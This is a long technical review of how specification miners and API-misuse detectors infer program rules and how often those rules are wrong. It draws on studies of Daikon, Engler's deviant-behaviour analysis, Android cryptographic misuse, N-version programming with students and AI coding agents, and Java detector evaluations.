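These results show that test runs can capture much of what a program does, but they don't show whether it does the right thing. Nimmer and Ernst note that no checker can assess whether something matches what the programmer intended, and this applies to all 530. If `withdraw` had been a twelfth program, the rule that balances stay above zero would have counted as verified. The rule that customers may withdraw everything wouldn't have counted as missing, because a proof that the program never crashes doesn't need it.

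Comparing inferred rules with rules that programmers wrote comes closer to measuring intent. In the programming language Eiffel, preconditions and postconditions, together called contracts, are part of the code. *Contracts written by people, contracts written by machines* (Meyer, 2009) explains that earlier versions of Daikon worked on languages without contracts, so the tool had to infer all of them. With Eiffel, researchers could ask whether Daikon infers the same contracts that programmers naturally write.

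In *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009) compared the contracts Daikon inferred with those programmers had written for 25 classes, from sources including standard libraries and student code. Daikon inferred more than 19,500 clauses. About a third were incorrect or irrelevant, but the relevant ones still outnumbered the programmers' own by about five to one. However, Daikon found only around 60% of the clauses the programmers had written. The programmers' contracts are also an imperfect standard, because contracts in practice are generally partial and occasionally wrong.

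The missing clauses may partly reflect the limits of the technique. *Inferring Better Contracts* (Wei, Furia and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that uses simple contracts already in the code to infer more sophisticated ones. The tool inferred 75% of the complete contracts. Part of its success therefore depends on statements of intent that programmers had already supplied.

Later results for Daikon on ordinary software are much worse. Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019), in *Are My Invariants Valid?*, sampled 35 methods from seven large C# projects and had two experienced programmers judge each of the 499 rules that Daikon inferred for them. The programmers considered 30% valid, 40% incorrect and 30% irrelevant to the method. The 30% valid is probably an overestimate, because they called a relevant rule invalid only if they had convincing evidence against it. They had also excluded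 rules about system constants, which made up more than a fifth of the original output.

One of the methods adds a number to a counter. Daikon inferred that the counter is always zero before each call, because the tests never called the method twice on the same counter. Hellendoorn and colleagues also cite *An Evaluation of Daikon*, in which Kim and Petersen had hoped to use invariants to check that a processor was executing a program correctly, but found the invariants mostly trivial or incorrect.

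| Study | Programs | What counted as a good rule | Share of reported rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimmer and Ernst | 11 Java programs | A static checker can prove it | 96% |
| Polikarpova and colleagues | 25 Eiffel classes | Correct and relevant | about 67% |
| Hellendoorn and colleagues | 35 C# methods | Valid and relevant, according to two raters | 30% |
| Chircop and colleagues | A Java banking system | Agrees with a handwritten specification | 28% |

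### Why the figures disagree

Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. Nimmer and Ernst wrote test suites for two programs that had none and extended most of the existing suites, some of which called each method only three or four times. They found that system tests, which exercise a whole application, gave good rules almost immediately. Unit tests, which check one component at a time, gave poor ones because they concentrate on boundary cases and make few calls. Hellendoorn and colleagues used each project's own unit tests. They accept that more varied tests would remove many errors, but don't expect this to happen in practice. Their projects were already well tested, and they argue that large programs have too many possible states for any set of runs to cover.

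The studies also scored different selections of rules. Nimmer and Ernst ignored rules that ESC/Java's language can't express, including many about lists and arrays. Hellendoorn and colleagues found that Daikon's elaborate rules about such collections were nearly always wrong. In one case, Daikon inferred that every name in a list of permitted names had to be either "Name" or "ToString". Leaving out many such rules would tend to raise the precision, although nobody has measured by how much on the same programs.

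Researchers also disagree about what makes a good rule. Ernst distinguishes *functional invariants*, which hold however anyone uses a procedure, from *usage properties*, which hold because of how this particular program uses it. In the text-replacement program, one procedure always received zero as its starting position. Knowing this usage property saved the two professors from having to understand cases that never arose. Ernst decided that the distinction doesn't matter to working programmers and stopped trying to report only functional invariants. Hellendoorn and colleagues, however, considered the rule that a counter starts at zero an error. Ernst's view is reasonable for a programmer who wants to understand the program as it is now, but someone who wants to know what the procedure should accept has to take Hellendoorn's.

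The low figures mostly reflect overfitting to the tests and an excess of irrelevant rules, neither of which involves bugs in the programs. If the rules were judged against the intended behaviour, those that encode defects would count as additional errors.

Hellendoorn and colleagues' remedy wouldn't catch rules that encode a defect. They trained a neural network to judge from a method's source code whether a rule is valid. To get enough training examples, they ran a random tenth of each project's tests, repeated this 100 times, and labelled a rule valid if it held every time. This exposes a rule that holds only for some selections of tests. But a rule that encodes a defect, such as balances staying above zero, would hold for every selection, so the network would learn to treat it as valid.

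### Searching for counterexamples

A more aggressive way to remove spurious rules is to write tests to break them. *Adversarial Specification Mining* presents DICE, which does this for rules about the order of calls. DICE first uses six templates to mine such rules from an existing test suite. A test generator called EvoSuite then tries to produce a run that violates each rule. It evolves new tests over many generations, discarding less promising ones and making small changes to the rest.

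A test refutes a rule only by breaking it. To find such tests for difficult rules, the search must keep those that come close, even if they do badly otherwise. DICE scores each test by how close it comes to breaking each rule and keeps the closest test for every rule not yet broken. It then builds a state machine from the new traces and the remaining rules. These models were more accurate than those of earlier miners and helped a separate testing tool reach more of the code in a file-transfer server.

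A search of this kind would rule out the 500 ceiling on withdrawals almost at once. It could not break the rule that balances stay above zero, because the closest it could get is a withdrawal that leaves exactly 1.

The search can also remove correct rules. Suppose a file library is meant to forbid reading from a closed file, but a bug allows it. The ordinary tests never try this, so the miner correctly reports that no read follows a close. The search then finds a test that reads from a closed file without an error, and the correct rule is removed. DICE cannot detect the mistake because it treats the new traces as "uncommon, but correct, usage patterns". *OASIs Oracle Assessment and Improvement Tool* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2018) adopts the same premise for assertions in general. The tool looks for runs in which an assertion fails although the program's behaviour is "deemed correct",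 and reports these as faults in the assertion. In `withdraw`, it would report a fault in a correct assertion that customers can take out the full balance.

Ranking the remaining rules may make the problem worse. *Fuzzing Class Specifications* (2022) describes SpecFuzzer, which generates a large variety of candidate rules, filters them with Daikon and ranks the rest by mutation analysis. Mutation analysis makes small deliberate changes to a program, on the assumption that they introduce bugs, and gives credit to rules that the changed versions violate. A common change is to replace "less than" with "less than or equal to", which would fix the bug in `withdraw`. If any test tries to withdraw a full balance, the repaired version will leave zero in the account and violate the rule that balances stay above zero, so the rule will earn credit for treating the repair as a bug.

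As a tool records more values, the conditions it reports can only become broader, a property that Li, Reichenbach and colleagues (2013) call monotonicity in *Second-Order Constraints in Dynamic Invariant Inference*. For `withdraw`, the broadening stops at a balance of 1, the lowest that the faulty code can produce. Li and colleagues let a programmer bring in values from elsewhere by stating how two procedures relate, without knowing the exact rules for either.

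Suppose the bank also has a procedure for closing an account, which requires a balance of zero, and the tests close a few new accounts that never held any money. A programmer might add the constraint that an account can be closed only in a state that a withdrawal could have produced. The tool would then count the zero balances seen at closing among the possible results of `withdraw`, and the lower limit would drop from 1 to 0. The programmer could write this constraint without noticing the bug, but would need to know that customers empty their accounts before closing them.

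## Can the most common behaviour be taken as the correct one?

In traces of the faulty `withdraw`, no customer takes out a full balance, so a miner has no correct run that contradicts the wrong rule. Traces of many programs that use the same library may contain both right and wrong behaviour. Miners that pool these traces usually treat the most common behaviour as correct. *Specification Mining*, a project page by the researchers who introduced the approach, states this as a probabilistic maxim, "Common behavior is correct behavior", and compares the method to voting.

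Taking the most common behaviour as the correct one is fairly reasonable, because everyone who uses a library has to follow the same rules, but people break them in different ways. One programmer forgets to close a file, another closes it twice, and a third reads from it after closing it. Each of these mistakes can be rare even if mistakes in general are fairly common. Testing helps too, because a program that breaks the rules will often crash or hang, and its programmer will then fix it before anyone else uses it.

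If programs make mistakes independently, the majority of even a small group can be very reliable. Suppose that each of 11 programs has a 90% chance of following a rule correctly. The chance that six or more get it wrong is about 0.0003, or 1 in 3,400. The rule can therefore be inferred from what most of the programs do, even if nobody has written it down and no single program is trustworthy.

### From a trace to a protocol

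Ammons and colleagues turned the maxim into an algorithm and illustrate it with their server program. In their example trace, the server listens on socket 7. The first client gets socket 8, and the server reads and writes on it twice before closing it. The second client gets socket 10, for one read and one write. Finally, the server closes socket 7.

The tool starts by working out which calls depend on which. For example, binding socket 7 to an address depends on having created it, whereas the reads on 8 and 10 are independent of each other. The tool can't work this out from the trace alone, so for each API an expert has to specify which arguments change an object's state and which depend on that state. The user also chooses a call as a *seed*, in this case the one that accepts a connection. Around each occurrence of the seed, the tool collects up to N calls that it depends on and up to N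 that depend on it, which gives one scenario per connection.

The tool then removes details that make similar scenarios look different. It drops buffer addresses and message lengths, renames socket 7 as x0 and both 8 and 10 as x1, and puts calls whose order doesn't matter into a standard order. If each kind of call gets a letter, with E for a read, F for a write and G for closing the connection, the first connection becomes ABCDEEFFG and the second ABCDEFG.

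An off-the-shelf learner converts these strings into a probabilistic automaton, a state machine in which each transition, or edge, records how often the scenarios use it. The learner starts with a tree that contains exactly the observed strings. It then merges states that are about equally likely to lead to the same short continuations. Merging creates loops, so the automaton may allow a connection with five reads even if no trace contains one.

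In the last step, a component called the corer removes rarely used edges. It can't choose them by raw count. In one of Ammons and colleagues' examples, the edges of a loop have counts of 10,000, while the edges leading in and out have counts of only 5, yet every scenario must pass through an entrance and an exit. The corer therefore calculates how likely a scenario is to use each edge at all, and removes the edges that fall below a cut-off. It also removes any states that have become unreachable, and discards the counts. For the server, this leaves the intended protocol, which allows any number of reads and writes per connection.

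A run that reached the server's faulty return statement would produce a scenario that stops after a write. If such runs are rare, the corer removes that ending, and a verifier that checks every path in the source code against the finished rule can then report the bug. But the corer would also remove a rare path that is correct, such as the proper response to an unusual network error.

### Bugs as deviations

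In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues applied the maxim to source code. They wanted to find errors in Linux and OpenBSD without first learning the rules, most of which the developers had never documented. Their tool used the code to infer what its programmers believed.

Some code leaves no doubt about what its programmer believed. One Linux driver checks whether the pointer `card` is null, meaning that it points to nothing. If it is, the driver prints an error message using data that `card` is supposed to point to. The check implies that the pointer is null at that moment, but the message implies that it isn't. Engler and colleagues call these MUST beliefs. When two of them contradict each other, there must be a mistake somewhere, and a reader can tell this without knowing which belief is right or which is more common.

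Other beliefs are only probable. A lock prevents two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. In an example by Engler and colleagues, a program holds a lock during three of its four uses of the variable `a`, but during only one of its three uses of the variable `b`. The programmer may believe that the lock protects `a`, and probably doesn't believe that it protects `b`, but either pattern could be a coincidence. For these MAY beliefs, the tool does compare how often the code follows a pattern with how often it breaks it.

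It provisionally treats each MAY belief as a rule and counts n, the number of places where the rule applies, and e, the number of places that obey it. It then calculates

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is a baseline rate of obedience, which Engler and colleagues typically set at 0.9. Suppose that 97 of 100 uses follow a rule. The numerator is 0.97 − 0.90, or 0.07. The denominator is the square root of 0.09/100, or 0.03. So z is about 2.3, which means that the observed rate lies 2.3 standard errors above the baseline.

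| Uses that follow the rule | z |
|---|---|
| 999 of 1,000 | 10.4 |
| 970 of 1,000 | 7.4 |
| 97 of 100 | 2.3 |
| 9 of 10 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 (the lock and `a`) | −1.0 |
| 1 of 3 (the lock and `b`) | −3.3 |

The score rises with the proportion of cases that follow the pattern. When that proportion is above the baseline, the score also rises with the number of cases. Like Daikon's confidence level, it doesn't show what causes the pattern, so 97 copies of one mistake score as well as 97 correct decisions.

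Daikon discards a rule at the first counterexample, whereas the tool by Engler and colleagues keeps the rule and reports the counterexample as a likely bug. A rule with no counterexamples is of little use to them, since it gives them nothing to report.

At first, they accepted every rule with z above a threshold and pooled the resulting error reports. A low threshold produced too many false alarms, and a high one left nothing interesting. They did much better by ranking the error reports themselves and inspecting them from the top until too many turned out to be false. To reduce coincidences, they also gave extra weight to function names that programmers choose to communicate a purpose, such as those containing "lock" or "free".

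They found hundreds of errors this way.

| What the tool looked for | Kind of evidence | Errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory or redundant tests for null pointers | Contradiction | 205 | 40 |
| Unsafe use of pointers supplied by users | Contradiction | 35 | 19 |
| Failing to check whether a call has failed | Majority | 195 | 37 |
| Using memory after releasing it | Majority | 23 | 11 |
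| Omitting the second call of a pair, such as unlocking | Majority | 23 | 11 |

About half of the errors came from contradictions, so only the other half are evidence for the maxim. Some of these were serious. One sound driver took the lock on the whole kernel, the core of the operating system, and never released it on one error path. Engler and colleagues had not written either operating system and admit that they could have misjudged some cases, but they sent almost all of the errors to the developers, who fixed many of them. The vote had only picked out suspicious lines, which the developers could confirm were wrong because they knew what the code was for.

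### Seventeen programs and one written rule

Ammons and colleagues tested their miner on a rule that was already written down, so they could check the result. X11, a system for displaying windows on Unix computers, has a "selection" mechanism that programs use for cutting and pasting. A program has to claim ownership of the selection, and the official manual requires the claim to include the time of the event that prompted it, such as a mouse click.

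One of the researchers ran 17 programs for a few minutes each, cutting and pasting and trying out other features. This produced 96 scenarios. The miner failed to find the rule when it learned from all the programs together. There were few traces, and several broke the rule. Ammons and colleagues had to remove the buggy traces first, and they wanted to know whether the miner could help.

They put the programs in random order and mined a rule from the first. An expert inspected the rule, and if it seemed wrong, they reshuffled the programs and started again. They then checked each remaining program against the current rule. If a program passed, they added its trace to the training set and the miner updated the rule. If it failed, the expert compared the scenarios that violated the rule with the manual. If the program's behaviour was correct, they added its trace to the training set too, which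 broadened the rule.

Their results cover 16 of the programs:

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| First program, accepted by the expert | 1 |
| Passed the check | 4 |
| Failed only because the mined rule was still too narrow | 6 |
| Failed because of a bug | 2 |
| Broke the written rule harmlessly | 3 |

The maxim's premise held, since 11 of the 16 programs followed the manual. The final rule, a state machine with only six states, also matched the manual closely, and the process exposed two real bugs. But finding the majority behaviour took more than a simple vote. One reason may be that X11 can deliver an event to a program in several ways, so the correct programs differed among themselves. Six of them failed the check at first only because the miner had not yet processed an example of their particular correct behaviour.

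Even with this process, the expert had to inspect 12 of the 16 traces, and used the manual as the standard for deciding that a trace was buggy. Only two of the 11 programs that failed the check contained bugs, and without a manual, somebody would have needed another way to identify them.

The training set was also too small for the corer, so the expert chose by hand which parts of the automaton to keep. Ammons and colleagues later compared the expert's choices with the corer's. The expert kept 12 of the 27 states and discarded 15, and the corer's choices differed on five. No probability cut-off could have reproduced the expert's choices, because scenarios passed through three of the kept states with probabilities of 5%, 6% and 9%, and through two of the discarded states with probabilities of 13% and 20%.

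The three harmless violations show that correct code can also be in the minority because it has an unusual purpose. Those programs used the selection mechanism to run their own communication protocols rather than to cut and paste, an exception missing from the manual. Similarly, a bank might deliberately require at least 1 to stay in every account. If most other banks let customers withdraw everything, a vote among them would flag that bank's correct code as a bug.

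### When most users are wrong

Programmers often get cryptography wrong, which makes it an exception to Engler and colleagues' passing remark that "programmers are usually right". In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) analysed 11,748 apps from 2012 that used Android's cryptographic operations. They checked the apps against six rules that come from cryptographic theory and professional standards, so the rules don't depend on what programmers usually do. Of these apps, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one of the rules.

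That figure alone doesn't refute the maxim. It includes every app that broke at least one of six rules, while a miner would take a separate majority vote on each rule. 3,644 apps, or 31%, encrypted data with a key written into the app, where anyone who takes the app apart can find it. A majority vote among all the apps would still reject that practice.

The majority was wrong on one rule, though. About 65% of the apps (7,656) used electronic codebook (ECB) mode, which encrypts data in separate blocks. Identical blocks produce identical output, so an eavesdropper can tell which parts of a message repeat. In 5,656 of these apps, the programmers had requested a cipher such as AES, which is a sound choice, but had not specified a mode, so the library used ECB by default.

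A miner that follows the simple majority would infer that apps should request AES without specifying a mode, and would report the apps that specified a safer mode as deviant. Engler and colleagues use a more cautious formula. With a baseline of 0.9, a practice followed by 65% of these apps has a z of about −90, so its exceptions would be near the bottom of the list. But the correct rule, never to use ECB, scores even lower, so the tool would be unlikely to lead anyone to the 7,656 apps that break it.

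Testing didn't correct this mistake because data encrypted in ECB mode still decrypts perfectly and the app works. The case for the maxim depended on programmers noticing when they misuse a library. They do notice when the misuse causes a crash, but not when it only makes a secret easier to guess. Egele and colleagues followed one open-source password manager whose author kept trying to improve it. Three of its versions had weak encryption but could still store and retrieve passwords. The earliest of these used ECB, the next used a better mode but started every encryption from the same fixed value, and the last chose that value with a random number generator unsuitable for cryptography.

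Later studies have found similar rates. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) cites 87% to 96% for Android apps that use cryptography, and Feichtner's *A Comparative Study of Misapplied Crypto in Android and iOS* cites 82% for iPhone apps. These figures count breaches of guidelines, not all of which are dangerous. Wickert and colleagues point out that earlier studies had not examined how valid or severe their findings were. In another project, researchers reverse-engineered 28 apps by hand to see whether the reported problems were exploitable, and found that 14 of the apps were open to attack (Help Net Security, *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities*).

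A mistake can also become common because people copy it. AdMob, Google's advertising library, encrypted the phone's location with a constant key, and 36% of the apps in Egele and colleagues' dataset contained AdMob. Counting each app separately would have counted one decision at Google thousands of times. Egele and colleagues avoided this by ignoring apps that used cryptography only inside certain popular libraries. Miners need a similar correction, but copies are harder to recognise when programmers paste code and then edit it.

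Engler and colleagues found many copy-and-paste mistakes in the operating systems. One misuse of a pointer appeared in 20 places, an error that left the kernel locked appeared in five drivers, and a use of released memory appeared in seven places. In a commercial system, four callers checked whether a function had failed, although it could no longer fail, or even return. An early version could fail, and programmers writing new code had wrongly assumed that the old checks still showed the correct way to call it.

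### Mistakes that independent programmers share

A majority is a reliable guide if most users are right and their mistakes are independent. If each program has only a 40% chance of being right, 11 of them produce a correct majority about 25% of the time, and 101 of them only about 2% of the time. More evidence makes the result worse. (The right behaviour might still be the most common one if the wrong programs were all wrong in different ways. But many rules leave only one way to be wrong, such as not closing a socket.)

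Correlated mistakes make the majority less reliable even when most users are usually right. In the earlier example, 11 programs each had a 10% chance of getting a rule wrong. If half of this risk came from misleading manuals, all of them would make the same mistake on one rule in 20. The majority would then be wrong about 5% of the time instead of 0.03%, and adding a thousand more programs wouldn't help.

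The obvious remedy is to use programs whose authors never copied from each other. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such authors make mistakes independently. The experiment concerned N-version programming, a technique for safety-critical systems in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the computer acts on the majority's output.

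Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same written specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

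Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests if their failures had been independent. The actual number was 1,255. Knight and Leveson calculated a z of 100.51 for this excess, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

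About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but can give different answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one student had overlooked one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so the students hadn't simply learned these mistakes from the same teachers.

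Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. If so, the claim that working programs are mostly free of mistakes is less reassuring, because the remaining mistakes will be the ones programmers tend to share.

Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misrepresenting it. The result invalidates the calculation that makes a small group of programs look almost infallible, but voting can still be useful. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so a vote among all of them would have been right on all one million tests.

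In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI systems. They used the same specification and varied the AI model, the software around it and the programming language. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from different companies.

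Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. The worst single program had failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group failed 419. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, very close to that maximum. This is what one would expect if voting eliminated the mistakes of individual programs but preserved the one that many of them shared.

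*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 12 language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs delivered less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only about a quarter when all the programs came from the same model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs at the largest or smallest permitted value. Withdrawing exactly the full balance is one such edge case, so several versions of `withdraw`, written separately from the same policy, might well contain the same wrong comparison sign.

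## How often are mined rules for using an API wrong?

A miner that treats the most common use of a library as the correct one will sometimes be wrong, and several studies have measured how often this happens with real Java code. Usually, a tool flags code that breaks the mined rules, and researchers check the warnings by hand. This gives the share of warnings that are false alarms (warnings about correct code), not the share of rules that are wrong, because one bad rule can raise hundreds of false alarms while another raises none.

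### Four detectors and 230 warnings

Amann, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors*, compared tools that look for API misuses, which are uses of a library that break its rules. They surveyed 12 detectors. The papers that introduced them had reported precision from 5.4% to 90.4%, each on its own choice of projects. None had measured recall, which requires a list of known misuses. Amann and colleagues had already compiled a list of 90, called MUBench, by reading more than 1,200 bug reports and surveying developers, and they added 10 more.

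They were able to run four of the detectors, all of which look for common patterns in a project and report rare departures from them. DMMC is the simplest. For each place where a program uses an object, it counts E, the number of places that call exactly the same methods, and A, the number that call the same methods and one more. It then calculates

strangeness = 1 − E / (E + A)

and reports the place if the result is above 0.97. Suppose that 98 places in a project write to a file and close it, and two places write without closing. For each of those two, E is 2 and A is 98, so the strangeness is 0.98 and DMMC reports a missing call to close.

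To measure precision, the researchers ran the detectors on five projects and reviewed up to 20 of each detector's top-ranked findings per project. Two reviewers judged each finding from the code and the library's documentation. Of 230 findings, 17 were real misuses, and three of those were duplicates. In all 14 distinct misuses, the code takes an element from a collection without checking that there is one.

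| Detector | Precision | Recall in realistic use | Recall with correct examples supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikanga | 11.4% | 13.2% | 20.3% |
| Jadet | 10.3% | 5.7% | 23.4% |
| DMMC | 9.9% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| GrouMiner | 0% | 0% | 48.4% |

DMMC's precision had been 74% in its first evaluation, which covered 19 findings from a single project. Detectors that look for only one kind of mistake may do better. The detector that reached 90.4% specialises in error handling, and Engler and colleagues also found mostly real errors with a tool that used a few narrow templates.

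To measure recall in a realistic setting, the test had each detector mine its patterns from the same project that contained the misuse. The 53 misuses in this test included the 14 that the detectors themselves had just found, which inflates their recall. The four detectors together found two of the other 39. DMMC found both, but ranked them 309th and 613th in its lists, where developers would be unlikely to look.

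The last column of the table comes from a test with 64 misuses. For each one, Amann and colleagues gave the detectors 50 copies of the corrected code, which ensured that correct use was more common than misuse. GrouMiner then found almost half of the misuses. It had found none before, evidently because a single project contains too few correct examples for it to learn from. All four detectors still missed more than half, partly because they don't record some relevant details of the code. None records the arguments of a call, for example, so none can detect whether a program has set an encryption object to encrypt or to decrypt.

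### Why correct code breaks the rules

The remaining 213 findings were false alarms. The largest group, 73 of them (34%), concerned code that was uncommon but legal. Java stores the contents of a map, a table of keys and values, as entries. Most code that reads an entry's key also reads its value, and two of the detectors turned this habit into a rule. They would object to this loop:

```
for (Map.Entry<String, Integer> entry : ages.entrySet()) {
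    names.add(entry.getKey());      // never calls getValue()
}
```

The loop only needs the names, and nothing in the library obliges it to read the ages as well.

Another 41 false alarms (19%) came from legal alternatives, where programmers had met a real requirement in a less common way. An iterator hands out the elements of a collection one at a time. Calling `next()` fails if no element is left, so most programs call `hasNext()` first. Three detectors learned that `hasNext()` must always come before `next()`, and raised 16 false alarms about code that made sure in another way:

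```
if (!names.isEmpty()) {
    first = names.iterator().next();    // never calls hasNext()
}
```

In 51 cases (24%), the detector had misread the code. The rule could be perfectly sound in such a case:

```
void save(Writer out) {
    out.write(text);
    finish(out);                        // finish() closes the writer
}
```

A detector that examines one method at a time doesn't see that `finish` closes the writer, so it reports a missing call.

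Most of the other false alarms also involved a check that the detector couldn't identify. In 26 cases, a class used an iterator internally and relied on its own callers to check for a next element. In 14, the program kept two lists of equal length and checked only one of them. Three came from a rule that programs must add to a piece of text twice, and five from bugs in the detectors.

By this count, 131 of the 213 false alarms (62%) arose because the rule was too strict. In the other 82, the detector misapplied the rule or malfunctioned, so the rule may have been right.

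### Rules that people wrote

*How Good Are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) tested 182 handwritten rules alongside 17 mined ones. Other researchers had written the 182 from the documentation of four central Java packages, by formalising the sentences about what programmers must or should do. Rules written this way can't pick up a popular mistake or an accident of the test data. The 17 mined rules came from a set of 223. Legunsen and colleagues dropped the other 206 after a brief inspection because they were too large to understand, concerned libraries that few of the test projects used, or imposed a pointless order on unrelated calls.

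A tool called JavaMOP watched 200 open-source projects while their tests ran, and reported every place where a sequence of calls broke a rule.

| | Handwritten rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| Too hard to judge | 12 | 10 |
| False-alarm rate, without the hard cases | 82.81% | 97.89% |
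| Rules that exposed at least one bug | 11 | 3 |

Both rates are higher than any in the earlier literature, where seven papers had reported rates between 0% and 73.9%. The difference between the two columns is hard to interpret because Legunsen and colleagues didn't inspect another 4,611 violations, which came from 21 handwritten rules they considered broken or unable to expose a real bug. If all of these were false alarms, the rate for handwritten rules would also be about 98%.

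The handwritten rules did badly mainly because their authors had simplified the real requirement, much as a miner does. One rule states that a program must call `hasNext()` before `next()`. Research papers in this field use it as their standard example. It exposed four real bugs and raised 150 false alarms, many of them about code that had checked the collection in some other way. Another rule forbids a program to change a map while looping over it. That can indeed cause a crash if the program adds a new key, but this loop only changes values:

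```
for (String key : prices.keySet()) {
    prices.put(key, prices.get(key) + 1);   // adds no new key
}
```

All nine reported violations of this rule were false alarms. Legunsen and colleagues asked other JavaMOP developers why anyone would want such a rule, and they replied that a simple rule is quick to write and the user can sort out the false alarms by hand. Some rules were accurate but pointless. Two rules against unnecessarily closing a stream, which is harmless, produced about a fifth of the false alarms.

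Legunsen and colleagues sent developers 95 bug reports with proposed fixes. *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, an extended version of the study by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, reports that the developers fixed or accepted 76 and rejected three. These replies are better evidence than the researchers' own judgement. For example, one maintainer explained that the library didn't need the proposed protection against simultaneous use during set-up because the documentation already told users not to attempt that.

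But developers also accept changes they don't think they need. Forty of the accepted reports came from the date library Joda-Time, and nearly all of those concerned one rule about emptying a buffer before reading the result. A Joda-Time developer wrote, "While I'm not convinced it is necessary, this will cause no harm."

Three years later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 161 of the handwritten rules and 18 larger, better-maintained projects. About 86% of the violations were false alarms. The researchers reported 75 bugs, and by the time the extended version appeared, developers had accepted 13 and rejected 16. Fifteen of the rejections came from one project, where at least two developers agreed that the missing checks were a good idea but thought these fixes would clutter the code. A developer's decision to accept or reject a report therefore doesn't prove whether there was a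 bug.

### Wrong rules that raise no alarm

Spurious, incidental and defect-encoding rules give different results in such tests. All three are defined in terms of a program, which for a library rule means all the code that uses the library. If correct code breaks a rule, the rule is false of that code and therefore spurious. The rules about map entries and `hasNext()` are spurious, as are the other rules that were too strict.

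An incidental rule raises no alarm until a program breaks it, and if the violation is harmless, the rule turns out to be spurious. One of the mined rules that Legunsen and colleagues tested forbade calling `hasNext()` twice in a row. Perhaps no program in the original traces had done so, but other programs do, without harm.

Rules that encode a defect can go unnoticed. Suppose the numbers in the file example were reversed, so that 98 places forget to close the file and only two remember. For each of the 98, E is 98 and A is 2, so the strangeness is 0.02. For the two correct places, A is zero because no other place calls the same methods plus one more, so their strangeness is zero. DMMC therefore reports none of the 100 places, and its false-alarm rate doesn't change. A detector that also looked for superfluous calls would report the two correct places, but only one of the 12 detectors that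 Amann and colleagues surveyed may be able to do this.

False-alarm rates therefore mostly measure how often rules are too strict. None of the causes of false alarms that Amann and colleagues list is a misuse so common that it was mined as the rule. Such misuses go undetected, so they lower recall instead. But the recall figures don't separate them from misuses that were missed because the project had too little correct code, and supplying 50 copies of the correct usage solves both problems.

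The closest thing to a direct measurement in their survey comes from Alattin, a detector that accepts several alternative patterns for the same call to reduce false alarms. It first looks for checks that appear in at least 40% of the examples, then searches the examples that lack them and also accepts patterns with at least 20% support. Accepting these alternatives reduced false alarms by 28.1% and raised precision from 29.5% to 37.8%. It also increased the number of missed misuses by 1.5%, because some misuses were common enough to be accepted as legitimate alternatives. This small increase covers only the misuses that Alattin newly accepted, not any that the main patterns already contained.

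It is easier to measure how much incorrect code a miner is likely to encounter. In *Active Learning of Discriminative Subgraph Patterns for API Misuse Detection*, Kang and Lo (2022) randomly sampled 500 API uses from 16 Java projects and had at least two people judge each one. They classified 115 uses, or 23%, as misuses. In H2, a database project, 43 of the sampled uses were misuses and 41 were correct. The sample mixes many APIs, so this doesn't show that most code in H2 misuses any particular one. But a miner that learned only from H2 would have poor evidence.

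Encryption is the clearest case of a misuse that could be mined as the rule. Kang and Lo give the example of a common pattern that requests DES, an insecure cipher. The four detectors Amann and colleagues ran couldn't have represented the correct rule, because a program chooses its cipher by passing an argument, and those detectors don't represent argument values.

### Newer detectors and their test sets

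Kang and Lo also examined the 81 patterns that an earlier detector, MUDetectXP, had mined from many projects for Java's `Map`. Of these, 72 had nothing to do with `Map`. Some described printing text, for example, which programs often do near a map. The other nine involved `Map`, but none expressed a real requirement, so all 81 were wrong as rules.

Their own detector, ALP, relies less on frequency. It collects about 2,300 examples of each API's use, and a person labels around 50 of them as correct or incorrect. ALP selects examples for labelling that differ from those already labelled but resemble many that aren't. It then keeps only patterns that are significantly more common under one label than under the other. It gives no verdict on code that is unlike all the examples it collected.

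| Detector | Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUDetectXP | MUBench | 34.1% | 43.3% |
| ALP | MUBench | 43.9% | 56.3% |
| MUDetectXP | Random sample of 500 uses | 27.6% | 29.6% |
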